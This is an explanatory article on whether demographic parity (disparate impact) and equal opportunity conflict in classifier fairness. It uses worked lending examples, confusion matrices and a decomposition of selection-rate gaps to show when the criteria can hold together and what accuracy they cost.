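# Do disparate impact and equal opportunity conflict? What the fairness impossibility results say

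## The two criteria and the terms needed to compare them

Research on algorithmic fairness examines how automated decisions affect different groups of people. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are rules that decide who receives something, such as a loan or a job interview. Two of the most common fairness measures are disparate impact, which compares how often a classifier selects people from each group, and equal opportunity, which compares how often it selects the qualified people from each group.

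A mortgage lender with applicants from two groups may want to approve similar shares of both. It may also want applicants who would repay to have the same chance of approval in either group. If the two groups repay at the same rate, a perfect predictor of repayment meets both demands. If the rates differ, a perfect predictor fails the first demand, so a lender that wants both has to accept some mistakes. In that case, if the lender also wants to approve equal shares of the applicants in each group who would default, only classifiers that predict no better than chance meet all three demands.

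### Counting decisions and outcomes

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical bank that receives more mortgage applications than it can investigate. The bank uses a classifier to preselect the applicants likely to repay on time, and tests it on 8,000 past applications whose outcomes it knows. Of these, 6,000 came from experienced workers (group A), of whom 2,000 repaid on time, and 2,000 came from young workers (group B), of whom 200 repaid on time.

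A confusion matrix crosses the classifier's decisions with what actually happened. For one version of the bank's classifier it looks like this:

| | A: repaid | A: did not repay | B: repaid | B: did not repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1,400 | 1,200 | 140 | 540 |
| Rejected | 600 | 2,800 | 60 | 1,260 |
| Total | 2,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 1,800 |

Selected people who repaid are true positives (TP), and selected people who did not are false positives (FP). Rejected people who repaid are false negatives (FN), and rejected people who did not are true negatives (TN). The rates used in the two criteria are fractions calculated from these counts and the size of the group, N.

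| Rate | Formula | Meaning for the bank | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / N | Share of the group that repaid | 33% | 10% |
| Selection rate (SR) | (TP + FP) / N | Share of the group that the bank selected | 43% | 34% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of repayers that the bank selected | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of repayers that the bank missed | 30% | 30% |
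| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of non-repayers that the bank selected | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of selected people who repaid | 54% | 21% |

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as the numerator. The true positive rate divides that number by everyone who repaid, while the positive predictive value divides it by everyone the bank selected. In group B, the true positive rate is 70% and the positive predictive value is 21%. The second is much lower because 1,800 of the 2,000 young applicants did not repay, and selecting 30% of those 1,800 produces 540 false positives, compared with 140 true positives.

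Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, link these two ways of counting to different points of view. Rates that start from the outcome fit the view of the applicants, who want the bank to treat people alike if they would repay alike. The bank knows only its own prediction when it decides, so rates that start from the decision fit its view.

A classifier's predictive signal is TPR minus FPR, which measures how well it separates people who repay from people who do not. For the bank, it is 0.40 in each group. A lottery that approved 30% of all applicants would pick 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers, so its signal would be zero. Most classifiers compute a score for each person and then select everyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both TPR and FPR, and the resulting pairs of rates form the score's ROC curve.

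### The fairness criteria

Each criterion below compares one or more of these rates across the two groups. The last column shows each criterion applied to the bank's classifier.

| Criterion | Formula | Plain reading | The bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | SR(A) = SR(B) | The bank selects the same share of each group | Fails: 43% and 34% |
| Disparate impact ratio | Lower SR / higher SR | How close the groups are to parity, where 1 is exact parity | 0.78 |
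| Equal opportunity | TPR(A) = TPR(B), or equivalently FNR(A) = FNR(B) | People who would repay have the same chance of selection in each group | Holds: 70% in both |
| Equalized odds | TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B) | The same is true of people who would repay and, separately, of people who would not | Holds: 70% and 30% in both |
| Predictive parity | PPV(A) = PPV(B) | Selected people repay at the same rate in each group | Fails: 54% and 21% |
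| Calibration | Among people with score s, the share who repay is s, in each group | A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment in either group | Needs the scores, which the matrix omits |

Any classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, because equalized odds includes that condition. Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity implies the other. The bank's classifier, for example, satisfies equal opportunity exactly but has a disparate impact ratio of 0.78, just under the 0.8 threshold from US employment guidelines that many fairness tools use.

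The criteria also require different information. An auditor can check demographic parity and the ratio just by counting decisions, but every other criterion requires knowing who would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues point out that trustworthy data of that kind are often scarce, and they give this as a reason parity is so common in practice.

A score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that predictive parity depends on how scores are distributed within each group. Suppose the bank selects everyone with a score above 0.5, and most of the selected people score near 0.9 in group A and near 0.6 in group B. If the scores are calibrated, about 90% of the selected people in A will repay, compared with about 60% in B. Chouldechova also uses a looser definition of calibration, under which a given score must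 correspond to the same probability in both groups, but that probability need not equal the score.

### Where the two criteria came from

The formulas are older than their use in machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in educational and employment testing looked for ways to measure whether a test was fair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces most of the modern criteria to that work. Darlington introduced a version of demographic parity in 1971 but discussed it only briefly. In 1973, Cole defined fairness as equal true positive rates, and Linn described equal positive predictive values without recommending them. Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds in 1976. Soon afterwards this line of research largely stopped, with no agreement on which definition to use.

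The disparate impact ratio came to machine learning from employment law. In 1978, four US federal agencies issued guidelines on hiring tests. Under their rule of thumb, a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's would generally count as evidence of adverse impact (Raghavan and Kim, *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*). *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) applies the rule to data sets, defining data as having disparate impact if the minority's selection rate divided by the majority's is 0.8 or less. The paper credits Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini with examining the 80% rule earlier, as part of a larger class of measures.

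Feldman and colleagues wanted a way to check for disparate impact without access to the algorithm. They proved that when the ratio is low, anyone who sees the decisions can guess people's groups better than chance. So if nobody can predict the group well enough from the other attributes in the data, no classifier that uses only those attributes can fall below the threshold. Their repair method therefore alters the attributes until nobody can predict the group from them. Other researchers use the ratio during training, which Raghavan and Kim describe as a search for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least four-fifths.

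Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the current form of equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They offered it, along with equalized odds, as an alternative to demographic parity, to which they had two objections. The bank's numbers can illustrate both.

One objection is that parity does not ensure fairness, because it allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose the bank picks 1,800 people from group A who would all repay, then draws 600 people from group B by lottery. Parity holds because the bank has selected 30% of each group, but it has selected 90% of the people in A who would repay and, on average, only 30% of those in B. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without ill will if the lender has little training data on one group.

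Their other objection is that parity rules out the ideal predictor whenever base rates differ. A classifier that predicted repayment perfectly would select 33% of group A and 10% of group B, a disparate impact ratio of 0.30. Hardt and colleagues argue that such a classifier can hardly be discriminatory, since its predictions match what actually happens. It satisfies equal opportunity because it selects every repayer in both groups.

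Requiring equal opportunity as well as parity would fix the problem in the lottery example, since the bank could no longer select 90% of one group's repayers and 30% of the other's. It would not answer the objection that parity rules out a perfect predictor, because when base rates are unequal, any classifier that meets parity must make errors, whatever other criteria it meets. Both objections assume that the records correctly show who is qualified, and Mitchell and colleagues list doubt about this as one reason people choose parity.

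### What “disparate impact” refers to

The terms in this literature are confusing, "disparate impact" most of all. In US law, it names a doctrine about practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) distinguish between the body of law, a court's or regulator's finding that someone has violated it, and the metric that computer scientists gave the same name. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), machine learning papers often use the term for any difference in classification outcomes between groups, intended or not.

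Authors who use "disparate impact" to mean a metric still disagree about which one. Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in a survey of fairness measures, use it for the ratio of selection rates and "demographic parity" for the difference between them, and allow a tolerance in each case. Mitchell and colleagues write of avoiding disparate impact by requiring demographic parity, so their use of the term covers any departure from exactly equal selection rates. A ratio of 0.95 would violate that standard but fall well within the bounds of Feldman and colleagues' definition.

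Chouldechova's title uses "disparate impact" in yet another sense. The paper studies scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and the term means that a penalty policy does unintended and disproportionate harm to one group. Suppose courts give the maximum penalty to every defendant labeled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. The expected difference in penalty between the groups is then the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties, multiplied by the difference in the share of each group labeled high-risk. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the difference in those shares is the difference in false positive rates. The paper is therefore mainly about error rates and predictive parity, and it sets demographic parity aside as hard to motivate for predictions of reoffending.

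In that setting, the "positive" outcome is the bad one. A defendant who would not have reoffended but receives a high-risk label is a false positive, whereas a reliable borrower whom the bank turns away is a false negative. A reader who applies the lending definitions to criminal justice will therefore look for the wrongly treated people among the false negatives instead of the false positives.

The choice of label even changes the disparate impact ratio, as Watkins and colleagues observe. The bank in the example selects 43% of group A and 34% of group B, for a ratio of 0.78, which is below the 0.8 threshold. For the same decisions, the rejection rates are 57% and 66%, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.86, which is above the threshold.

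Demographic parity is also called statistical parity, group fairness or equal acceptance rates, and equalized odds is also called error rate balance, separation or disparate mistreatment. The names don't reliably indicate what the law or philosophy they evoke requires. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter in Hilde Weerts's online textbook, describes demographic parity as very loosely inspired by disparate impact law, and equal opportunity as very loosely inspired by the egalitarian ideal of the same name.

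"Disparate impact ratio" means the lower selection rate divided by the higher, and "demographic parity" means a ratio of exactly 1. References to the legal concept of disparate impact always include the word "doctrine." Group A has the higher base rate and group B the lower. A positive outcome is the one that qualifies a person for selection, such as repaying a loan.

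## How selection rates depend on error rates

An identity relates a group's selection rate to its true and false positive rates. It shows how much a difference in true positive rates adds to a difference in selection rates, and is enough to determine whether either criterion implies the other.

### The selection rate of one group

Everyone the bank selects is either a true positive or a false positive. Repayers make up a share p of the group, and the bank selects a fraction TPR of them, so true positives make up p × TPR of the group. Non-repayers make up the remaining 1 − p, and the bank selects a fraction FPR of those. The selection rate is the sum:

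SR = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

For the bank's classifier, this gives 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.433 in group A and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34 in group B, matching the rates calculated earlier from the counts. Bargh and colleagues call this version of the classifier operating point B, a label unrelated to group B. Their table lists the rate for young workers as 0.33, but the bank selected 680 of the 2,000, which is 0.34.

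The selection rate is therefore a weighted average of the true and false positive rates, so it lies between them. In a group with few qualified people, the false positive rate gets most of the weight. The bank selects 70% of the young workers who repay but only 34% of young workers overall, because nine in ten do not repay and the bank selects 30% of those.

Very different error rates can produce the same selection rate, so an auditor cannot infer the error rates from the selection rate alone. Suppose the bank selects 600 of the 2,000 young applicants, or 30%. It could select all 200 repayers and 400 of the 1,800 non-repayers, for a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 22%. It could also select no repayers and 600 non-repayers, for rates of 0% and 33%.

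Bargh and colleagues plot all such combinations as a straight line whose slope depends on the base rate. At a fixed selection rate, every extra repayer the bank selects must replace a non-repayer. In group B, 18 of these swaps lower the false positive rate by one percentage point and raise the true positive rate by nine, because non-repayers outnumber repayers nine to one. In group A the ratio is two to one, so lowering the false positive rate by one point raises the true positive rate by only two.

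### The gap between two groups

Subtracting group B's selection rate from group A's gives the selection gap. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, add and subtract p(A) × TPR(B) and (1 − p(A)) × FPR(B), which leaves the total unchanged but lets them sort it into three terms:

SR(A) − SR(B) = p(A) × (TPR(A) − TPR(B)) + (1 − p(A)) × (FPR(A) − FPR(B)) + (p(A) − p(B)) × (TPR(B) − FPR(B))

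In a small example from *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020), all three terms are nonzero. A lender has 60 applicants from an orange group, of whom 40 would repay, and 40 from a blue group, of whom 20 would repay. Its model approves 28 repayers and 8 defaulters from the orange group, and 8 repayers and 4 defaulters from the blue group. The orange group has the higher base rate, so it takes the place of group A. The lender approves 60% of the orange group and 30% of the blue group. The true positive rates are 70% for orange and 40% for blue, and the false positive rates are 40% and 20% (the paper's text swaps the two false positive rates, but the counts are clear).

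We can trace the 30-point gap by giving the orange group the blue group's error rates one at a time. If the lender approved only 40% of orange repayers, the orange selection rate would fall from 60% to 40%. If it then approved only 20% of orange defaulters, the rate would fall to 33.3%. Both groups would now have the same error rates, but the orange selection rate would still be 3.3 points above the blue group's 30%, because a larger share of the orange group would repay.

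| Term | What it measures | Orange and blue groups | The bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive term: p(A) × (TPR(A) − TPR(B)) | Unequal treatment of qualified people | 0.200 | 0 |
| False positive term: (1 − p(A)) × (FPR(A) − FPR(B)) | Unequal treatment of unqualified people | 0.067 | 0 |
| Base-rate term: (p(A) − p(B)) × (TPR(B) − FPR(B)) | What remains when both groups have B's error rates | 0.033 | 0.093 |
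| Selection gap | Sum of the three | 0.300 | 0.093 |

The disparate impact ratio equals 1 minus the gap divided by the higher selection rate. For the bank, that is 1 − 0.093/0.433, or 0.78.

The sizes of the terms depend on which group's error rates are replaced, and that choice is arbitrary. The calculation above gives the orange group the blue group's error rates. If the blue group were given the orange group's error rates instead, the first two terms would be weighted by the blue base rate, and the three terms would be 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The total would still be 0.30, but the true positive term would be half of it instead of two-thirds. So an auditor can say that unequal true positive rates contribute to a selection gap, but their exact share depends on this choice.

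In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) derive the same split for the whole distribution of a score, so it works for scores as well as yes-or-no decisions. Each group's score distribution replaces its selection rate, and the score distributions among its qualified and unqualified members replace its true and false positive rates. Picking a threshold turns each distribution back into a single rate. If a lender moves its threshold, the three terms will change but still add up to the selection gap.

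The base-rate term is the difference in base rates multiplied by the classifier's predictive signal in group B. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds, the other two terms are zero and the base-rate term is the whole gap. Bargh and colleagues also describe an operating point A, at which the bank selects 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in both groups, as a lottery would. The table compares point A with operating point B and a perfect predictor.

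| Classifier | TPR, both groups | FPR, both groups | Signal | SR in group A | SR in group B | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating point A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Operating point B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.433 | 0.340 | 0.093 |
| Perfect predictor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.233 |

All three classifiers select repayers at the same rate across groups, and they do the same for non-repayers. The gap between the groups' selection rates widens as prediction improves, until it equals the gap in base rates when prediction is perfect.

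### Why neither criterion includes the other

In *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, Liu and Vicente (2020) call the equal opportunity gap a component of the disparate impact gap. This is partly right, because the disparate impact gap includes a true positive term. But the terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. The disparate impact gap can therefore be zero when its terms are not, and the true positive term can be zero when the others are not. Two counterexamples are enough to prove that neither criterion implies the other.

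The first example has parity without equal opportunity, like the earlier case in which the bank chose from group B by lottery. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with 500 qualified people in A and 250 in B. An employer selects 300 qualified people from A and 300 people at random from B. Group A's true positive rate is 0.6 and its false positive rate is 0. In group B, random selection makes both rates 0.3 on average. The true positive term is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15 and the false positive term is 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15, so they cancel. The base-rate term is zero because group B's true and false positive rates are equal.

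Parity can coexist with unequal true positive rates even when the classifier predicts better than chance in both groups. At the operating point Bargh and colleagues call D, the bank selects 35% of each group and 30% of the non-repayers in each. It selects 45% of the repayers in group A and 80% of those in group B. The true positive term is −0.117, and the base-rate term of 0.117 cancels it. Parity alone also does not determine which group's qualified people do better. In the employer's case, qualified people in group B had the worse chance, whereas here repayers in group A have it.

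Rivas and Frank prove that parity places no limit on the difference in true positive rates. In their construction, half of each group is qualified. A classifier that selects every qualified person in one group and every unqualified person in the other selects 50% of each group, but its true positive rates are 100% and 0%. Selecting a smaller fraction of these people, equal in both groups, can produce any smaller difference. The construction shows what is possible under parity, and Rivas and Frank do not claim that their trained models come near these extremes.

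The bank's operating point B is the second counterexample, with equal opportunity but not parity. Its true positive rates are equal, but nothing offsets the base-rate term, so selection rates still differ by 0.093. Equal opportunity and parity can both hold when base rates differ, but only if the false positive term exactly cancels the base-rate term.

*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) avoids the signed differences used in this result. It instead uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is never negative. The parity gap is then how much a decision reveals about a person's group, and the equalized odds gap is how much it reveals about the group to someone who already knows whether the person is qualified. The paper splits these gaps into nonnegative parts and finds that the gaps overlap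 but neither contains the other.

Two of the classifiers above show that either gap can occur without the other. A perfect predictor with unequal base rates has a parity gap, since a selected applicant is more likely to come from group A. It has no equalized odds gap, because anyone who knows whether the applicant would repay learns nothing more about the applicant's group from the decision. Rivas and Frank's extreme classifier has an equalized odds gap but no parity gap. It selects half of each group, so the decision alone reveals nothing about a person's group, but the decision and the outcome together reveal it completely, since every qualified person it selects belongs to the same group.

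### Which criteria do imply others

Equalized odds implies equal opportunity, and demographic parity implies that a classifier passes the four-fifths rule, since equal selection rates have a ratio of 1, which is above 0.8. Neither implication holds in reverse.

Whether equalized odds implies parity depends on the base rates.

| If a classifier meets | does it also meet | when base rates differ? | when base rates are equal? |
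|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes |
| Demographic parity | Four-fifths rule | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Only if its signal is zero | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | Demographic parity | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

When base rates are equal, the base-rate term disappears and the selection gap becomes

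SR(A) − SR(B) = p × (TPR(A) − TPR(B)) + (1 − p) × (FPR(A) − FPR(B))

Equalized odds makes both remaining terms zero, so parity follows. If each group has both qualified and unqualified people, the equation also implies that any two of equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates guarantee the third. A classifier that meets parity and equal opportunity in this setting therefore also meets equalized odds.

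Equal opportunity still does not imply parity by itself. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 500 who are qualified, and an employer selects 350 of the qualified people in each group, so the true positive rate is 0.7 in both. The employer also selects 200 unqualified people from group A but only 50 from group B. The selection rates are then 55% and 40%, a ratio of 0.73, which fails even the four-fifths rule. The whole 15-point gap comes from the difference in false positive rates.

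Rivas and Frank show that the two measures move together when groups have equal base rates and equal false positive rates. The selection gap is then the base rate p times the gap in true positive rates. With a base rate of 20%, a 10-point gap in true positive rates produces a 2-point gap in selection rates, and closing one gap closes the other. Training a classifier to meet parity does not guarantee either condition.

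Equal base rates make it possible to meet every criterion of this kind at once, because the two groups can then have identical confusion matrices when counts are expressed as shares of each group (Defrance and De Bie, 2025, *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*). Equal base rates do not guarantee that the criteria will be met. The employer who selected 200 unqualified people from one group and 50 from the other could have met both criteria by selecting 125 unqualified people from each group.

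## Satisfying both criteria exactly, and what it costs

A classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity and still predict better than chance, even when base rates differ. Because group B has a smaller share of qualified people, the classifier must select unqualified people from group B more often than unqualified people from group A to equalize the groups' overall selection rates.

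### The false positive rates that both criteria require

Let t be the true positive rate and q the selection rate, each the same in both groups. The identity for a group's selection rate becomes q = p × t + (1 − p) × FPR, and the false positive rate is the only unknown left:

FPR = (q − p × t) / (1 − p)

The hypothetical bank has an operating point of this kind, which Bargh and colleagues call C. In each group, the bank selects 70% of the repayers and 30% of all applicants at C. The formula gives a false positive rate of 10% in group A and 25.6% in group B, and the counts give the same rates.

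| Operating point C | Group A (6,000 people) | Group B (2,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, repaid | 1,400 | 140 |
| Selected, did not repay | 400 | 460 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 25.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 77.8% | 23.3% |
| Predictive signal | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy | 83.3% | 74% |

Accuracy here is the share of decisions that are correct. Bargh and colleagues chose these counts for illustration and did not derive them from a score, so point C shows that the arithmetic works, but not that a real lender's data would allow it.

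Subtracting one group's false positive rate from the other's gives

FPR(B) − FPR(A) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (t − q) / ((1 − p(A)) × (1 − p(B)))

For point C, the difference is 0.233 × 0.4 / (0.667 × 0.9), or 0.156. It grows with the gap in base rates and with t − q, which is how much a repayer's chance of selection exceeds the average applicant's. Any classifier that predicts better than chance has t above q, so the difference is positive and defaulters in group B have a better chance of approval than defaulters in group A. Bargh and colleagues call this favoritism toward the young workers in terms of false positive rates.

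The positive predictive values also have to differ. In each group, PPV is p × t / q, and since t and q are shared,

PPV(A) / PPV(B) = p(A) / p(B)

Neither t nor q appears in this ratio, so the bank cannot change it by gathering better data or moving its thresholds. With base rates of 33% and 10%, a selected applicant from group A is always 3.3 times as likely to repay as one from group B. PPV cannot exceed 100% in group A, so it cannot exceed 30% in group B, which means that at least 70% of the young workers the bank selects will fail to repay on time.

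### Limits on the two shared rates

The bank cannot choose t and q freely, because a false positive rate has to lie between 0 and 1. That requires

p × t ≤ q ≤ 1 − p × (1 − t)

in each group. The lower limit applies because the bank has to select at least the repayers it has promised to select, and the upper limit because it has to reject at least the repayers it misses. Both limits are tighter in group A, which has more repayers. A classifier that beats chance also needs q to be below t, which is stricter than the upper limit. The useful combinations are therefore those with

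p(A) × t ≤ q < t

If the bank wants to select 70% of repayers, it can set the selection rate anywhere from 23.3% to just under 70%. A range like this exists unless everyone in group A is qualified, so differences in base rates don't otherwise make the two criteria incompatible.

The signal in each group is (t − q) / (1 − p), which is smaller in B than in A. At point C it is 0.44 in B and 0.60 in A. When base rates differ, a classifier that meets both criteria must predict less well in the group with the lower base rate, at least by this measure.

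### Defrance and De Bie's proof and accuracy bounds

Defrance and De Bie prove the feasibility result in a survey of seven fairness definitions, where they find that every pair is possible. They call a pair possible if each cell of both confusion matrices can still vary over a range of values, and if this holds for a whole region of base-rate pairs. This excludes pairs of definitions that work only when base rates are equal, or that force some cell to be zero.

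The two confusion matrices have eight cells. Fixing the base rates leaves four of them free, and parity and equal opportunity each remove one more, leaving two degrees of freedom that correspond to t and q. Defrance and De Bie extend the argument to any number of non-overlapping groups. Once the decision maker has picked the two shared rates, each additional group gets its own false positive rate. The group with the highest base rate determines which pairs of shared rates are possible.

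Their definition does not require a classifier to beat chance, so it would count a combination of criteria as possible even if only random classifiers satisfied it. This matters when they add a third criterion, but not for parity and equal opportunity alone, because every q between p(A) × t and t gives a classifier that beats chance.

Defrance and De Bie also work out the accuracy that each pair of criteria allows. Let m be the share of group B who are qualified but missed, and w the share who are unqualified but selected. In the notation used here, their formulas are

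Accuracy in B = 1 − m − w

Accuracy in A = 1 + (p(A) − p(B)) − m × (2p(A) − p(B)) / p(B) − w

At point C, m is 0.03 and w is 0.23, which gives 74% and 83.3%, as in the table. In the second formula, w has to be at least (p(A) − p(B)) × (1 − m/p(B)), since group B needs enough false positives to make up for its shortage of qualified people. This bound keeps the formula from giving an accuracy above 1. If the classifier misses nobody who is qualified, w is at least p(A) − p(B), so accuracy in group B is at most 1 − (p(A) − p(B)), which is 76.7% for the bank.

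Parity alone forces this much error. If 10% of a group would repay and the bank selects 30%, it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least p(A) − p(B), whatever common selection rate the bank chooses. Bargh and colleagues cite a bound of this kind from Zhao and Gordon.

Equal opportunity does not raise that minimum, but it determines which group the errors fall in. Under parity alone, a bank with perfect foresight could reach the minimum by selecting 10% of each group, approving every young repayer and turning away 1,400 experienced workers who would have repaid. It could also select a third of each group, approving every repayer along with 467 young workers who would default. Under both criteria, only the second option reaches the minimum, because the first selects all of the young repayers but only 30% of the experienced ones.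 All of the unavoidable errors are then loans to young workers who will default.

### The two criteria as lines on a plot

A plot with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis shows the same result. Parity restricts each group to the straight line of rates that produce q. The line's slope is −(1 − p)/p, which is −2 for the bank's group A and −9 for its group B. Bargh and colleagues prove that the two lines cross where both rates equal q, which is the point a lottery would produce.

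Equal opportunity adds a horizontal line at height t, and each group must be where that line crosses its own parity line. Both parity lines pass through the lottery point, where the true and false positive rates are both 0.3. At point C, where the true positive rate is 0.7, group A's false positive rate is 0.1 and group B's is 0.256, because group B's parity line is much steeper. The lines spread apart as they rise from the lottery point, so the difference in false positive rates grows with t − q.

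These lines show what the criteria require, while a score's ROC curve shows what the bank can achieve by setting a threshold. Suppose the score has the same ROC curve in both groups. Bargh and colleagues consider a bank that uses a different threshold for each group to reach parity. Group B's steeper line meets the curve higher up, so B has higher true and false positive rates, and equal opportunity fails. If the bank instead gives both groups the same true positive rate, they are at the same point on the curve, so their false positive rates are also equal. Parity then fails because the base rates differ.

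As long as the shared curve keeps rising, no pair of thresholds satisfies both criteria unless it selects everyone or no one. To satisfy both otherwise, at least one group needs a point off the curve. Hardt and colleagues describe how to reach one by choosing between two thresholds at random. Applicants who pass both are always selected, those who pass neither are always rejected, and those who pass only the lower one are selected with a set probability. Varying the thresholds and that probability produces every point between the curve and the diagonal.

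### A worked example with 4,000 people in each group

What a lender gives up to satisfy each criterion depends on the score it uses. Suppose it has 4,000 applicants in each group, of whom 2,000 would repay in group A and 1,000 in group B, so the base rates are 0.5 and 0.25. In both groups the ROC curve is TPR = √FPR, so a threshold that approves 25% of defaulters approves 50% of repayers. This score is fairly weak, since a random repayer would score higher than a random defaulter from the same group only two times out of three.

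If the score is each applicant's true probability of repaying, the most accurate rule is to approve everyone above 50%. In group A this selects 1,000 repayers and 500 defaulters, for a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.25. Keep that rule for group A and compare four rules for group B:

| Rule for group B | TPR | FPR | Repayers selected | Defaulters selected | Total selected | Accuracy in B |
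|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.167 | 0.028 | 167 | 83 | 250 | 77.1% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.5 | 0.25 | 500 | 750 | 1,250 | 68.8% |
| Parity, by threshold | 0.56 | 0.313 | 560 | 940 | 1,500 | 65.5% |
| Both criteria | 0.5 | 0.333 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 62.5% |

The most accurate rule uses the same 50% cutoff for group B as for group A. Few people in group B clear it, because repayment is rarer there, and the rule rejects five out of six of the group's repayers. The disparate impact ratio is 250/1,500, or 0.17.

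Equal opportunity requires the lender to lower group B's cutoff to 25%. It then approves another 333 repayers and 667 defaulters. The ratio rises to 0.83, which happens to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

Exact parity by threshold requires lowering the cutoff a little further, to about 23%. Of the 250 additional people approved, 60 would repay. People in group B who would repay now have a 56% chance of approval, compared with 50% for those in group A.

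To satisfy both criteria, the lender has to select 1,500 people from group B, of whom exactly 500 would repay. Compared with the equal opportunity rule, it approves 250 more people, all of whom default. Compared with the parity rule, it replaces 60 repayers with 60 defaulters. Adding equal opportunity to parity therefore lowers the chance of approval for qualified people in group B from 56% to 50%, and it does not help those in group A, whose rule has not changed.

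The accuracy figures give equal weight to rejecting someone who would repay and approving someone who would default. By this measure, rejecting everyone in group B would score 75%, better than any of the three rules that meet a fairness criterion. A lender that thought rejecting repayers was the worse mistake would lose less by meeting a fairness criterion, and might choose a lower cutoff even without one.

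### What happens when both groups' rules can change

Holding group A's rule fixed makes the comparison simple, but it overstates how much accuracy must be lost to satisfy the fairness criteria. Group A's rule is at its most accurate point, where a small change barely reduces accuracy, while the criteria have pushed group B's rule far from its own most accurate point. The most accurate solution would therefore adjust both rules. The table shows the share of correct decisions across all 8,000 applicants.

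| Criterion | Overall accuracy, A's rule fixed | Overall accuracy, both rules chosen together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Equal opportunity | 65.6% | 68.1% |
| Parity | 64.0% | 67.4% |
| Both | 62.5% | 65.6% |

When both rules can change, meeting both criteria lowers accuracy by 4.2 percentage points instead of 7.3. The best solution selects only 625 people from each group, compared with 1,500 before. They include 500 repayers from group A and 250 from group B, so the true positive rate is 25% in both. The accuracy loss is smaller mostly because the lender makes fewer loans, and half of the group A repayers who would have been approved under the original rule are now rejected. A lender that had to make a fixed number of loans could not reduce the loss this way.

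*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) describes the most accurate classifier under parity alone or equal opportunity alone, assuming that the true probabilities are known. Under parity, the classifier makes the same adjustment for every member of a group, while under equal opportunity the adjustment is proportional to a person's probability of being qualified. Either way, each group has its own threshold, which is why the second and third rules in the example need no randomness.

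In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) handle several criteria at once by searching over each group's true and false positive rates. Parity, equal opportunity, and overall accuracy are all linear in these rates, so finding the best pair of points under the two ROC curves is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. They then mix thresholds to reach those points while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. The method requires knowing each applicant's group and estimating the curves from data. Jiang and Dobriban warn that with small samples, the estimated constraints may leave no solution.

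A better score raises accuracy under both criteria, but satisfying them still reduces accuracy. If the lender in the example could predict repayment perfectly, it would make no mistakes without a fairness criterion. The most accurate way to satisfy both criteria would be to approve the 2,000 repayers in group A, the 1,000 repayers in group B and 1,000 defaulters in group B. Overall accuracy would be 87.5%, so the loss of accuracy would have grown from 4.2 to 12.5 percentage points.

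### Why group B ends up below its own ROC curve

In the fixed-rule example, group B needs a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.333. No single threshold gives both rates, because the score separates repayers from defaulters better than this, which puts the required point below the ROC curve. A threshold that selects half of the repayers selects only 25% of the defaulters, and one that selects a third of the defaulters selects 58% of the repayers.

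One way to achieve this is a partial lottery. The lender takes the 2,000 highest-scoring applicants in group B, of whom 667 would repay and 1,333 would default, and draws lots to pick 1,500 of them. On average, 500 of those picked would repay and 1,000 would default. This is a case of Hardt and colleagues' mixture of two thresholds, in which the higher threshold is so high that nobody passes it.

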